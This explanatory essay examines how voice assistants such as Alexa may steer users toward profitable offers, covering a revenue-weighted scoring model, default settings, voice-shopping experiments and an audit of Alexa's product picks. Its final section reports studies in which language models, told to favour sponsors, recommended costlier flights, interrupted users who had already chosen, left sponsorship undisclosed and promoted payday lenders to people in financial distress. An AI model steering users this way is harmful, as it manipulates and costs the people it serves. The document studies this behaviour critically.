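On average, the subscription offer makes users slightly worse off. If 50 people hear it, the interruptions cost them $2.50 in total, one person accepts and gains $1, and the seller makes $30. An assistant that scored offers only by their value to the user would never make this one. But the offer scores higher than silence once w exceeds 0.05, and higher than the timer reminder once w exceeds 0.3.

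Between those two values, the assistant speaks too often. It still gives the timer reminder when one would help, but it also offers music when it should stay silent. This happens even if the company values a dollar of its own revenue at only a little over five cents of benefit to the user. Above 0.3, the assistant also chooses the wrong subject, offering the cook music instead of a timer reminder. This is harder to notice, because Alexa makes one remark either way and the cook never finds out what the other would have been.

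Better targeting reduces unnecessary remarks but can worsen the choice of what to suggest. Suppose the company learns to offer the subscription only to people who are three times as likely to want it. Then p rises to 0.06 and U to 0.01, so the offer is slightly better for the user than silence. But R also triples, to 1.80, so the offer beats the timer reminder once w exceeds about 0.08, compared with 0.3 before, even though the reminder is still much more useful to the cook. Raising the margin or adding downstream impact to the expected revenue has a similar effect.

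A company can end up with a large w without anyone choosing a number, for example by rewarding a bandit system for sales or telling the team that writes the prompts to increase music subscriptions. Amazon's 2020 description includes no revenue term, and nobody outside the company can tell whether one has existed before or since. A single odd remark proves little, because a poor guess about what the user wants can sound just like a sales pitch. Stronger evidence would be Alexa repeating a profitable offer that people accepted far less often than its free tips.

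### The risk of driving users away

In the scoring model, the risk of losing annoyed users lowers an offer's expected value. Suppose each remaining user is worth $100 in future profit and a music offer leads one listener in a thousand to stop using the speaker. The expected loss is ten cents per offer, which leaves 50 of the 60 cents of revenue. The offer would have to drive away six listeners in a thousand to cancel out the revenue.

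Amazon warns outside developers in *How to Design for In-Skill Purchasing* that a badly timed offer may make customers leave for good. The guide includes a deliberately bad example, a trivia game that tries to sell the player something six times, once just as she is closing it. The recommended version makes no offer on the first play, later waits until the player has finished the day's free questions, and never offers more than one product at once. Customers have to decide during the message or in the eight seconds that the microphone stays open afterward.

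This advice protects customers from pestering, but its aim is to sell. According to the guide, the best time to ask is when the customer is most inclined to say yes. In the trivia game, one such moment comes when a player has used up the day's free hint and says "I don't know", which is when another hint is most useful and hardest to refuse.

The fear of losing users restrains a company only if it can see the losses, and its fastest data doesn't show them. Customers accept or decline an offer within seconds, but someone who gives up on a speaker may do so months later, after hundreds of remarks, with no single remark as the obvious cause. Miksik and colleagues had a similar problem with the proactive device they built. They wrote its rules for speaking by hand, partly because they lacked training data and because the available feedback, such as a user's apparent emotions, was weak, indirect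 and sometimes long delayed.

Acceptance rates can rise as users leave. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 owners accept an offer, a rate of 2%. If 200 of the owners who never accept offers get annoyed and unplug their speakers, 20 out of 800 now accept, and the rate rises to 2.5%. A team that watched only this figure would think its suggestions were getting better.

The remedy is to give a random group of customers no suggestions for several months and compare how many leave with how many leave among other customers. The test has to be large. Under standard statistical assumptions, a company needs about 3,800 people in each group to detect a rise in acceptance from 2% to 3%, but about 315,000 to detect a rise in departures from 2% to 2.1%. Amazon could run a test that large, since more than 600 million Alexa devices are in use, but it hasn't published one. Outsiders have to rely on articles such as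 *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (Schmid, 2026), which lists suggestions that amount to thinly veiled advertisements among the reasons but doesn't report how many people left because of them.

PPC Land notes that Alexa's routines and automated home modes make it harder to switch to another assistant. Someone whose lights and locks run through Alexa will probably put up with more interruptions than someone who uses a speaker only for timers and could replace it with a kitchen timer.

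### When people welcome an interruption

The scoring model sets c at five cents, but its value really varies because the same remark can be more annoying in some situations than in others. Miksik and colleagues tested this with 20 people in a London laboratory furnished like a living room. Pairs of strangers watched film clips or read while a small robot with a moving head announced emails, appointments, news, weather and traffic. Sessions lasted 20 minutes with 12 messages or 40 minutes with 26, so the robot had a message to deliver about every minute and a half.

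In half the sessions, the robot read out each message as it arrived, in random order. In the others, it put urgent messages first, grouped minor ones together and kept private ones until the participant was alone. Both versions delivered the same number of messages. Participants noticed little difference when messages were infrequent, but strongly preferred the sorted version when messages came often. One participant found the unsorted messages so invasive that it was impossible to concentrate, and another said there was barely time to think.

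Participants raised privacy more than any other subject. Almost all disliked the robot reading personal messages aloud in front of a stranger, and one was delighted when it waited and then said, "Looks like we're finally alone". Most also liked a warning before it spoke. The robot took about two seconds to raise its head and light up, and without that signal some people missed the start of the message. Participants also asked for shorter updates and for ways to pause, skip or filter them.

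Most participants saw benefits in a device that speaks first, but the study was small, no one was older than 36, and the researchers built the robot themselves. All the messages were meant to be useful, so the results show that good timing makes useful information more welcome, but not whether it would do the same for a sales pitch. An advantage of a "by the way" remark is that someone has just spoken to the speaker and is probably still in the room. They may be busy or have company, though, which a wearable might be better able to sense.

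In an online survey for *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (2021), Völkel, Buschek and colleagues asked 205 native speakers of British English to write imaginary conversations with a perfect assistant, one with no technical limits. Most of the conversations were about everyday situations, such as going to bed before an early meeting. The user spoke first in 91.9% of the 1,835 conversations. The main exception involved loud music and sensitive neighbours, where the assistant spoke first in 27.3% of conversations, which suggests that people welcome a warning when they may not have noticed a problem.

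83.4% of participants wrote at least one conversation in which the assistant proposed a next step. This was most common when the user was setting an alarm or looking up film times. In one conversation, the assistant found a showing and offered to book the tickets. In another, it offered to turn the heating on earlier because the morning would be cold. People seem to like suggestions that continue what they have already started. This fits Long and Chilton's finding that real Alexa users disliked suggestions partly because they were unrelated to the command.

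The offer to book cinema tickets was commercial, but participants were imagining perfect assistants and had little reason to imagine one that earned a commission. One participant asked for coffee on offer at local supermarkets, and the assistant checked them and recommended a two-for-one deal at Morrisons. An assistant run by a shop has less reason to check its competitors' offers.

### What is on by default, and how to turn it off

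Owners can turn off some suggestions, but most of Alexa's are on by default.

| Feature | At first use | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **"By the way" remarks** | On | Say "Alexa, stop by the way" |
| **Hunches** (smart-home suggestions, such as turning off a light) | On | Say "Disable Hunches" or use the Alexa app |
| **Acting on hunches without asking** | Off when launched in 2021 | Leave it off |
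| **Adaptive Content** (changes an Echo Show's home screen with the viewer's distance) | On | Use the device's display settings |
| **Sponsored ads on an Echo Show** | On | No off switch |

Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off* confirms that hunches are on by default. Higginbotham described switching them on in 2021, so Amazon may have changed the default since then. Amazon's *Turn Adaptive Content On or Off* calls Adaptive Content optional, though it is also on by default.

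Owners have had to search for the command that stops Alexa's "by the way" remarks. Wawro, the Tom's Guide editor, looked through the app's menus on and off for years without finding a setting, then got the phrase from an Amazon representative, who said it would stop the remarks for good. A writer for Lifehacker Australia had asked Alexa not to suggest things, with no effect. The exact phrase worked, and the suggestions had not returned when the article appeared in 2024. Requiring a particular phrase is poor design, because a person who tells a voice assistant to stop making suggestions has already made the wish clear.

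The command may not work permanently for everyone. According to Livingetc's *How to Stop Alexa Suggestions*, some owners hear that Alexa will avoid follow-up suggestions in future, while others hear only that it will "snooze" them for now, without saying for how long. The article includes a workaround from Reddit, in which the owner creates a routine in the Alexa app, types "stop by the way" as a custom action and sets it to run automatically every morning. These accounts all concern the original Alexa, and it is unclear whether the command works the same way in Alexa+.

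The command also does not affect other suggestions. Livingetc lists separate switches for deal recommendations, reorder recommendations and "Things to Try". Someone who wants a quiet speaker may have to find five different controls, including the one for hunches.

The assistant itself has also become a default. *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Amazon began moving some Prime members to Alexa+ in January 2026 without asking them first. Users complained on Reddit about consent and the lack of control. In August, Amazon began automatically upgrading compatible Fire TV devices in the United States, whether or not their owners had Prime.

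Owners can leave Alexa+ by saying "End Alexa+". According to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*, the device then returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode on, which lets people make another request without repeating the wake word. Anyone who doesn't want the microphone to stay open after a reply has to turn the mode off with a second command.

Echo Show owners have less control over advertising than they used to. In July 2024, Android Authority (2024) told readers they would see no ads on the home screen if they switched off every category of home content. Amazon's *Customize the Home Screen on Your Echo Devices with a Screen* still lists switches for these categories, and owners can use them to hide Amazon's own recommendations, their frequent orders and suggestions of local places. None of these carries a "Sponsored" label. As of early December 2026, the ads that do carry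 the label still appear to have no off switch. Owners can hide a particular ad for 30 days, either directly or by reporting it as offensive or inappropriate, which also starts an investigation.

The review *Amazon's giant ads have ruined the Echo Show* describes ads for elderberry supplements, protein crisps and tabletop picture frames, none of which much interested the reviewer, and quotes Amazon admitting that some of the "randomness" isn't great. Turning off interest-based advertising wouldn't have helped, because Amazon would still show ads but wouldn't use the owner's interests to choose them. Opting out therefore protects some privacy but could make the ads even more random.

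## Why one spoken option steers a buyer more than a list

When a customer types "hiking backpack" into Amazon's website, they see a page of backpacks, but when they ask an Echo speaker to buy one, they usually hear about only one. Steering, or directing a user towards the option that pays the recommender more, is easier on the speaker because the customer is less likely to notice a better backpack.

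Speech makes products hard to compare because it doesn't last. In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz compares listening to spoken options to hearing a waiter recite the specials. By the end, the diner struggles to recall the first dish, whereas a printed menu lets them look back. Listeners have the most trouble with facts that mean little on their own, as prices often do. Most people know what to make of "brand new", but learning that a dictionary has 20,000 entries only helps if they remember that another has 10,000.

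An assistant also controls the order in which shoppers hear about products. In *Sales Policies for a Virtual Assistant*, Ba, Mendelson and Zhu (2020) point out that shoppers on a website largely direct their own search, while a voice assistant presents one product at a time and shoppers must reject each one to hear the next. They cite earlier research in which people who tried products in sequence often chose the last one. This is consistent with an advantage for the first product, because a shopper who accepts the first offer hears no others, so it is also the last.

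### What it is worth to be the one option

A simple example shows how the effort of listening helps whichever product comes first. Suppose the products in a shop are worth between nothing and $10 more to a shopper than they cost, with every value in between equally likely. The shopper has found one worth v. The expected gain from looking at one more is:

G(v) = (10 − v)² / 20

Continuing makes sense only if this gain outweighs the effort of looking. On a screen, glancing at another product might take effort the shopper values at five cents, so they should keep going until they find one worth at least $9. Listening to another description while remembering the first might take 80 cents' worth of effort, so they should accept anything worth at least $6. The shopper is being sensible in both cases, but a company that picks the first product can sell a much worse one by voice. In the scoring model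 described earlier, that $3 difference leaves room for the company's revenue to influence which product it picks. A shopper who trusts the assistant to have already found the best product will expect to gain even less by asking for another.

A product gets much more exposure as a speaker's only suggestion than as one result in a list. In *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) estimate the difference using a marketing figure that 35% of Amazon shoppers click the first search result. If 35% of the shoppers who reach each later result also click it, the second result gets about 23% of clicks and the sixth about 4%. On a speaker, one product gets all the attention, so going from sixth place on the page to being Alexa's pick increases a product's exposure about 25 times.

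Selling one product at a time isn't always worse for the buyer. In Ba and colleagues' mathematical model, a web page generally earns the seller more than a voice assistant does, because the page commits the seller to several offers at once. But the model assumes that shoppers are perfectly rational and know roughly what the products they haven't heard about are worth to them, whereas someone buying a backpack from a speaker usually has no idea what else is available.

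### Experiments comparing voice with screens

*Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) reports eleven studies of whether people spend more when they shop by voice. In most, participants heard or read the same offer and chose between a basic option and a more expensive one.

| The more expensive option | Participants | Chose it by voice | Chose it on a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A snack with a coffee** | 171 | 74.1% | 60.0% |
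| **Faster delivery** | 191 | 44.4% | 30.0% |
| **A stadium seat with a better view** | 175 | 74.0% | 20.4% |
| **Faster delivery of an iPad** | 218, including a third group | 51.9% | 23.2% |
| **A luxury box of chocolates** | 234 | 51.5% | 35.0% |
| **Faster delivery of headphones** | 216 | 34.3% | 22.2% |

The stadium result is unusually large, and the other differences range from 12 to 29 percentage points. The coffee study is one of the most realistic tests because participants spent real money that the researchers had given them and kept the change. However, its result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

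The third group in the iPad study typed to a chatbot that followed the same script as the voice assistant. Only 23.8% of them paid for faster delivery, almost the same as on the web page, so having a conversation didn't explain the difference. Another study found the effect when people listened to the offer and answered with a keyboard or mouse, but not when they read it and answered aloud.

The chocolate study suggests that listening matters because people remember prices less well when they hear them than when they read them. Participants afterwards answered questions about the prices and flavours they had just heard or read. Listeners got an average of 1.35 price questions right, compared with 2.47 for readers, but both groups did equally well on flavours. Listeners had taken in what was attractive about the luxury box but lost track of its price, which helps anyone selling an upgrade.

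These participants heard about both options, so speech can favour the expensive one even when the assistant leaves nothing out. The effect may be weaker with Alexa+, though nobody seems to have tested this. In a study of 115 shoppers, 62.9% chose faster delivery with a voice assistant, compared with 39.5% with a person using the same script. Park and colleagues think that rigid, error-prone assistants add to the mental effort, and that smoother conversation may reduce it.

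Speech also makes a recommendation more persuasive. In *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019) had 724 people choose among three options, one of them recommended, and found that people followed spoken recommendations more than handwritten ones. The team's full series had five experiments with 6,103 adults. Reese (2023) reports in *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* that the effect was small but consistent, and that artificial voices produced it too. Text was as influential as speech if each word vanished shortly after it appeared, which suggests that people feel an urge to act on information before it is gone. The messages were short and people decided soon after hearing them, much as they would after a suggestion from Alexa.

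Voice doesn't always help the seller. In *Not-so Easy Listening*, which covers fifteen experiments, Munz and Vicki Morwitz found that listeners chose recommended products more often than readers did but also put off choosing more often. In another of their experiments, people tried to reorder snack bars that were out of stock, and the assistant offered a substitute with larger bars, better nutrition and higher ratings. Most readers accepted it, but listeners were significantly less likely to, apparently because they had trouble telling that it was better.

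Stating the comparison outright, for example by saying how much more protein the new bar contains, made the products easier for listeners to compare. But the company that owns the assistant decides which comparisons it makes, so the assistant could mention the extra protein and leave out the higher price.

### How often people accept the first offer

In *The Role of Trusting Beliefs in Voice Assistants during Voice Shopping*, Mari and Algesheimer tested shopping through Alexa with about 180 people. SwissCognitive (2020) reports that 60% of them bought the first brand Alexa recommended and 83% bought one of the first three.

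In a larger experiment, Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer (2025), in *AI-Assisted Shopping on Voice Assistants*, asked 484 people in Switzerland to buy four AA batteries through an app that imitated Amazon's voice shopping. The app first offered either Amazon Basics or Duracell, at either 4.95 or 6.95 Swiss francs. Participants said "yes" to buy or "no" to hear another offer, which the app drew at random from 35 brands and five prices. The descriptions were otherwise identical. Half the participants bought the first batteries offered. Those who heard the higher price first were more likely to pay it, even though it was 40% above the lowest price.

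The first offer was a default, what happens if the user makes no other choice, and it strongly affected what people bought. But batteries are cheap, and the participants were mostly young and new to voice assistants. No group shopped on a screen for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from voice.

AI shopping software can also favour the first option. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested AI agents that choose products for shoppers. They picked the first-listed option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products otherwise differed little. The paper did not test Alexa, but if an assistant uses a similar model to choose from a list before it speaks, the list's order could affect what the user hears.

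### An audit of Alexa's picks

Dash and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of what Alexa selects. They gathered 1,000 popular shopping queries on Amazon's Indian site and had a computer voice ask an Echo Dot to buy each item. At the same moment, they searched for the item on Amazon's desktop site, using the same Prime account, internet address and delivery address. They then compared Alexa's pick with the unsponsored desktop results.

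Alexa typically named one product with its price, sometimes added delivery details, and said it had put the product in the cart. The customer could review it there or buy it immediately by saying "order it now". Alexa didn't place an order unless the customer confirmed, but anyone who wanted a different product had to find it themselves.

Alexa usually gave a short reason for its pick, describing 662 of the products as "Amazon's Choice" and 251 as "a top result". For the other 87, it gave explanations such as the product being the best-selling option. Alexa's pick matched the first desktop result for only 32% of queries. Dash and colleagues repeated 100 of the searches 14 times over two weeks and got a similar figure, 35%, so the mismatch was not limited to one day's rankings.

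| Position of Alexa's pick in the desktop results | "Amazon's Choice" | "A top result" |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 39% | 19% |
| **Outside the first five** | 26% | 52% |
| **Missing from the first page** | 8% | 26% |

The researchers asked 100 experienced Amazon shoppers what they took these phrases to mean. For "a top result", 62% expected the very first result and another 33% expected one of the first five. The paper's headline finding, that Alexa's use of the phrase didn't match users' understanding in 81% of cases, relies on the stricter interpretation. "A top result" could reasonably mean one of several, but about half of the products didn't meet that looser definition either. The phrase is hard to defend for the 66 products that weren't on the first page.

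The "Amazon's Choice" explanation was more accurate. Amazon said the label highlighted highly rated, well-priced products that were ready to ship. All 662 of these products had an average rating of at least four stars out of five, roughly what most of the shoppers took "highly rated" to mean. But 61% of the shoppers expected a "well-priced" product to be among the five cheapest on the page, and only 23% of Alexa's picks were. Many customers would therefore have expected something cheaper, though the other picks weren't necessarily overpriced, since the cheapest backpack may be smaller or flimsier. More than half the shoppers said they would be likely to buy a product with either explanation.

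The same 100 people then each judged ten pairs of products, comparing Alexa's pick with the first desktop result. The pairs came from 30 queries where the two differed, and people saw each product's title, price, average rating and number of ratings. They preferred the desktop result 73% of the time. Alexa's pick was the clear favourite for only two of the 30 queries. The two results differ for 68% of requests, so if those 30 queries were typical, shoppers would prefer the top desktop result to Alexa's pick for about half of all requests.

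That estimate is rough. Most participants were men, most were in their twenties, and they read the options instead of hearing them. They also didn't see delivery times, which may partly explain some of Alexa's choices. More importantly, the audit didn't establish whether Amazon earned more from Alexa's picks than from the products they displaced. It found a mismatch between what Alexa offered and what people wanted, which could come from steering or from a poor selection method.

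The researchers have since become more cautious. In *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) call the survey "suggestive evidence" that most people prefer other products to Alexa's choices. They add that, depending on who sold the products, Amazon might have been favouring its own business, which competition rules in some places restrict. But a neutral ranking to compare against is often hard to find, and the way a shop presents its products can change people's preferences.

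All this evidence concerns the older Alexa, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable audit of Alexa+. In the closest recent work, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,536 text answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google Search. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference for one in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so a confident "I'd buy this one" may not reflect a stable judgment. An auditor of Alexa+ would therefore need to ask each question several times.

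### What the Fire TV figure can show

Fire TV customers pick the top recommendation over 40% more often with Alexa+, but Amazon hasn't published the starting rate, so the rise could be from about 10% to 14% or from about 50% to 70%.

Amazon credits smarter film recommendations, and this is plausible. People can now ask for a top-rated thriller and then narrow it down to something newer or with a female lead. With these details, Alexa+ should be better at finding a film they want, and they should accept its first suggestion more often.

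People might also have become more willing to accept whatever comes first. A fluent assistant may sound more convincing and offer fewer choices. Workflow Labs research cited by PPC Land found that Amazon's shopping assistant reduces a page of about 50 products to around five named recommendations. If Alexa+ does something similar with films, people could accept its top suggestion more often simply because it has fewer rivals.

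Speech should have a weaker effect on Fire TV than on a speaker, because the screen means viewers don't have to remember every option. Voice control may still change what people rent on a television. Park and colleagues analysed 2018 records from 15,585 households that started using a voice assistant with a video-on-demand service. In the six months after they got it, the households rented about 3% fewer films than in the six months before, but paid 22% more per film on average. The households chose to use the assistant and the study had no comparison group, so other changes in their habits may explain some of the increase.

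Amazon's Fire TV figure could reflect better matching, greater deference from viewers, or both. The kinds of requests may also have changed, and a viewer who asks for any good thriller is easier to satisfy than one who wants a particular film. Greater deference would amount to steering only if Amazon used it to promote films that earn the company more. Amazon has a reason to do this, since Amazon Ads sells sponsored places in answers to film requests on Echo Show displays. But the Fire TV figure doesn't separate rentals or sponsored titles from films that viewers can watch at no extra cost.

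### Telling help from steering

Someone who needs batteries for a smoke alarm probably doesn't want to hear about 35 brands. If the first offer is decent, accepting it saves time with little downside, and the audit's "Amazon's Choice" products all had good ratings. In Mari and colleagues' battery experiment, people who listened to fewer options were more satisfied with their decision and more willing to let Alexa handle future purchases. But they chose how many options to hear, so satisfaction may have led them to stop early. They also never learned what the remaining options were.

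Amazon could test whether Fire TV customers pick the top suggestion because it matches their tastes better or because they defer to the assistant. It would randomly assign customers to four groups, one for each combination of old or new recommendations and old or new assistant, and measure how often each group picks the top suggestion.

| | Old recommendations | New recommendations |
|---|---|---|
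| **Original Alexa** | 50% | 52% |
| **Alexa+** | 68% | 70% |

In this case, almost all of the 40% increase would come from how Alexa+ presents its suggestions, because the new recommendations add only two points with either assistant. If the 68% and the 52% were swapped, nearly all of the increase would come from better recommendations.

A second test would swap the first and second suggestions at random. If people accept the second-best film almost as often as the best one when Alexa offers each first, they are responding more to position than to quality. Amazon could then check how many of them finish the film. For shopping, it could show a random group of voice customers the full list of products just before they pay and count how many switch.

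These tests would measure how much the assistant influences buyers. To find steering, an auditor would also need to know what Amazon earns from each suggestion, including advertising fees, and whether the products suggested first are more profitable than customers' later choices would justify.

Outsiders would struggle to collect this data. *Straight to the Product* (2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their browsing at twenty large retailers. Of the visits that followed a recommendation, 89% didn't come through a link from the assistant, and most of these shoppers arrived through a web search. A shop that sees only the search can't tell that an assistant suggested the product. Amazon runs both the assistant and the shop, so it can connect what Alexa recommended with what the customer bought, returned or replaced.

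## What language models do when told to favour a sponsor

Newer assistants such as Alexa+ run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and compose each reply afresh. A company that wants such an assistant to favour a sponsor can add a sentence to the system prompt, the text the operator gives the model before the conversation starts. It may not need to retrain the model or rewrite its ranking software. The model takes the system prompt into account in every reply, but users normally don't see it.

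There is no public evidence that Amazon or Google has instructed its speakers to favour a sponsor. Researchers have tested operator instructions of this kind on ordinary chatbot models, but only in text. Voice assistants usually compose a reply as text before converting it to speech, so a model's tendency to pick the sponsor should carry over. Users may learn less about the alternatives, though, because spoken answers are shorter and leave out more. Commercial assistants also have their own training, filters and product search, any of which could strengthen or weaken the instruction's effect.

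### A flight that costs $750 more

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven ways a model can put a sponsor ahead of a user. It can recommend a more expensive product, interrupt a purchase to promote a rival, describe the sponsor's product too flatteringly, fail to disclose the sponsorship, or hide a flaw. It can also refer the user to a paid service for a job it could do itself, or recommend something harmful. The list draws on American advertising law and on the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of cooperative conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the listener needs but no more.

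In the first experiment, 23 models acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had two flights with similar schedules to choose from. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, from a sponsoring airline, cost $1,200 to $1,500, about $750 more on average. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem in writing before answering).

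The instruction to favour sponsors was mild. The wording was "prioritize displaying" their flights in one version, "try to guide customers" towards them in another, and a statement that company guidelines recommended favouring them in a third. No version required the model to recommend a sponsor every time, and changing the wording made no significant difference.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Customers who always took the advice would have overpaid by an average of about $620 with Grok and $210 with Claude.

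Claude never chose the sponsored flight with reasoning on, so given its average, it must have chosen that flight in more than half the trials with reasoning off. The difference matters for smart speakers, which have to answer quickly and may skip reasoning. In those trials the researchers also told the models to add nothing to their answer, which is close to how Alexa names a single product.

Reasoning didn't protect customers in general, though. Across the models, it raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to richer customers by 17.5 percentage points, and the nine-point fall for poorer customers was within the margin of error. Larger versions of Claude and Gemini served customers better than smaller ones, but larger versions of Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama served them worse.

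### Interrupting someone who has already chosen

The second experiment most closely resembles Alexa's "by the way" remarks. The customer asked to book the cheaper flight by name, so the helpful response was to book it. The researchers counted how often the model brought up the sponsor's flight anyway. The ranges in the table cover richer and poorer customers. In the last two columns, they also cover both reasoning settings where the researchers tested both.

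| Model | Mentioned the sponsor's flight, with reasoning | Mentioned it, without reasoning | When mentioning it, described it more favourably | When mentioning it, left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 100% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 93–94% | 81–83% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 66–93% | – | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 56–69% | 82–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |
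| **Qwen-3 Next** | 31–55% | 97–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| **Llama-4 Maverick** | 31–53% | 81–94% | 11–19% | 74–96% |

Even Claude, which was among the most restrained models in the first experiment, interrupted most customers. (The paper's prose gives Claude lower rates of 28% and 50%, which conflict with its own results table.)

The researchers found no false statements about prices, journey times or stopovers. The models influenced customers through what they emphasised and what they left out. Grok, Gemini and Claude always gave the price, but Qwen-3 Next omitted it in up to 49% of the replies that mentioned the sponsor's flight. The models omitted the sponsorship much more often, 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues call this concealment, which may be too strong a word, since the system prompt didn't ask the models to disclose the sponsorship. Claude almost never talked up the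 sponsor's flight or revealed the sponsorship, so a listener would have heard a fair description of a second flight with no way of knowing why the assistant had brought it up.

Some of these interruptions might have happened without a sponsor, because the researchers gave the model details of both flights and it might have mentioned the second one for completeness. Wu and colleagues don't report a comparison without the sponsorship instruction, so it isn't clear how many of the interruptions the instruction caused. The descriptions are stronger evidence. Grok described the sponsored flight as the better one about 95% of the time. Because the sponsors were random, an impartial assistant should do so at most half the time, and less often given the flight's price.

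A third experiment covered users who, like a cook asking for a timer, weren't shopping. A student asked for help with a maths problem, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote the study services Chegg, Brainly and Photomath when the model believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Every model solved the problem. Grok 4.1 Fast then promoted a study service in 47% of its replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, although a student who already has the solution hardly needs one. GPT-5.1 never did. Reasoning made some models promote the services more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 13% to 74%.

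### Steering richer customers more

The models recommended the expensive flight 64.1% of the time to customers who seemed better off, such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed less well off, such as fast-food workers and single parents. The gap between the two groups was 62 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only two for Claude 4.5 Opus.

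Income may not explain all of this. The richer customers in the prompts were flying to a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat, while the poorer ones had urgent problems with family, housing or work. A model could have treated the poorer customers more gently because of those problems.

To measure the effect of money more directly, the researchers told the models how much the customer had and what commission the site would earn. They then fitted this equation:

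log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β·(c₁ − c₂)/W + γ·r·c₂

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The cheaper flight costs c₁ and the sponsored one c₂, W is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. α is the model's general leaning towards sponsors, β its sensitivity to the customer's extra cost, and γ its sensitivity to the commission. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but only 0.4% for someone with $200,000, so a model with a large β will steer the richer person towards the sponsored flight more. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but less consistently to the commission.

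Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The model recommended the sponsored flight to 10–15% of customers with $500, about 71% of those with $5,000, and 88–93% of those with $200,000. Since $500 would barely buy the cheaper ticket, most of the increase came from customers being able to afford the sponsored one. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% never changed the rate by more than five percentage points.

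The scoring model described earlier gives more weight to suggestions that earn the company more. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead behaved as if it gave every sponsor the same fixed bonus. An airline paying a 1% commission did about as well as one paying 20%, so an operator could cost its customers far more than it earned. At 1%, the site would earn about $13.50 on a ticket that cost the customer an extra $750.

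The neurosurgeon gets nothing in return for the $750, so steering the rich more than the poor is less fair than it might sound. Some models also steered poorer customers more often than richer ones. In the interruption test, with reasoning on, Llama-4 Maverick brought up the sponsor's flight with 53% of poorer customers and 31% of richer ones. Qwen-3 Next did so with 55% and 31%.

### Repeating the experiments

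Maier and colleagues reran all the experiments on twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. When given a similar instruction to favour sponsors, the open models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. All ten open models steered richer customers more, but the difference was statistically significant for only three.

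The team's first attempt produced very different numbers because of three mistakes that the original paper's description did not prevent. Like Wu and colleagues, the team used another language model as a judge to label the replies. They limited the judge to 64 tokens, or fragments of words, and it used them all on hidden reasoning before it could give a verdict. The software recorded every reply as "unclear", and the sponsored rate was 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% that the original results implied.

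Another mistake affected models that put their answers in a different data field. The software saved these answers as blanks and never judged them. Finally, the judge read the models' private reasoning as well as their replies. When the reasoning contained the phrase "Sponsoring Partners", copied from the system prompt, the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the customer. This made models appear to leave out the sponsorship only 3% of the time. In the corrected results, the open models left it out in 72% of the replies that mentioned the sponsor's flight.

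The choice of judge still mattered after these corrections. Three judges labelled the same 1,000 replies and put the sponsored rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed even more about whether a reply had disclosed the sponsorship. The finding that many models favour sponsors holds under all three judges, but a count such as 18 out of 23 is less certain, because a model near 50% could fall above or below that line depending on the judge.

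The two papers also agree less closely than Maier and colleagues suggest. The α of 0.81 that Maier and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 Turbo is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%, while the original paper's 0.86 appears to be a probability already. In the interruption test, GPT-3.5 Turbo brought up the sponsor's flight in 11% of their trials, compared with 73–86% in the original. GPT-4o did so in 79%, which is within the original range.

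The most consistent results came from a test involving payday lenders, which make short-term, expensive loans that can trap borrowers in debt. Users said, for example, that their rent was due or that they couldn't afford insulin for a younger brother, and asked what to do. The system prompt included an instruction to promote two such lenders when the model believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of replies, while each of the other nine models did so in at least 60%. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday loans in all 200 replies, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

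The replication's figures may be somewhat too high. Maier and colleagues searched for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply warning against these loans would have counted as promoting them. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated this kind of error at below 2%. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if none of the 30 replies contained an error, the true rate could be nearly 10%.

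A spoken offer of a payday loan could be more dangerous than a written one. Park and colleagues found that people remember prices less well when they hear them, and the price is the main reason to avoid such a loan.

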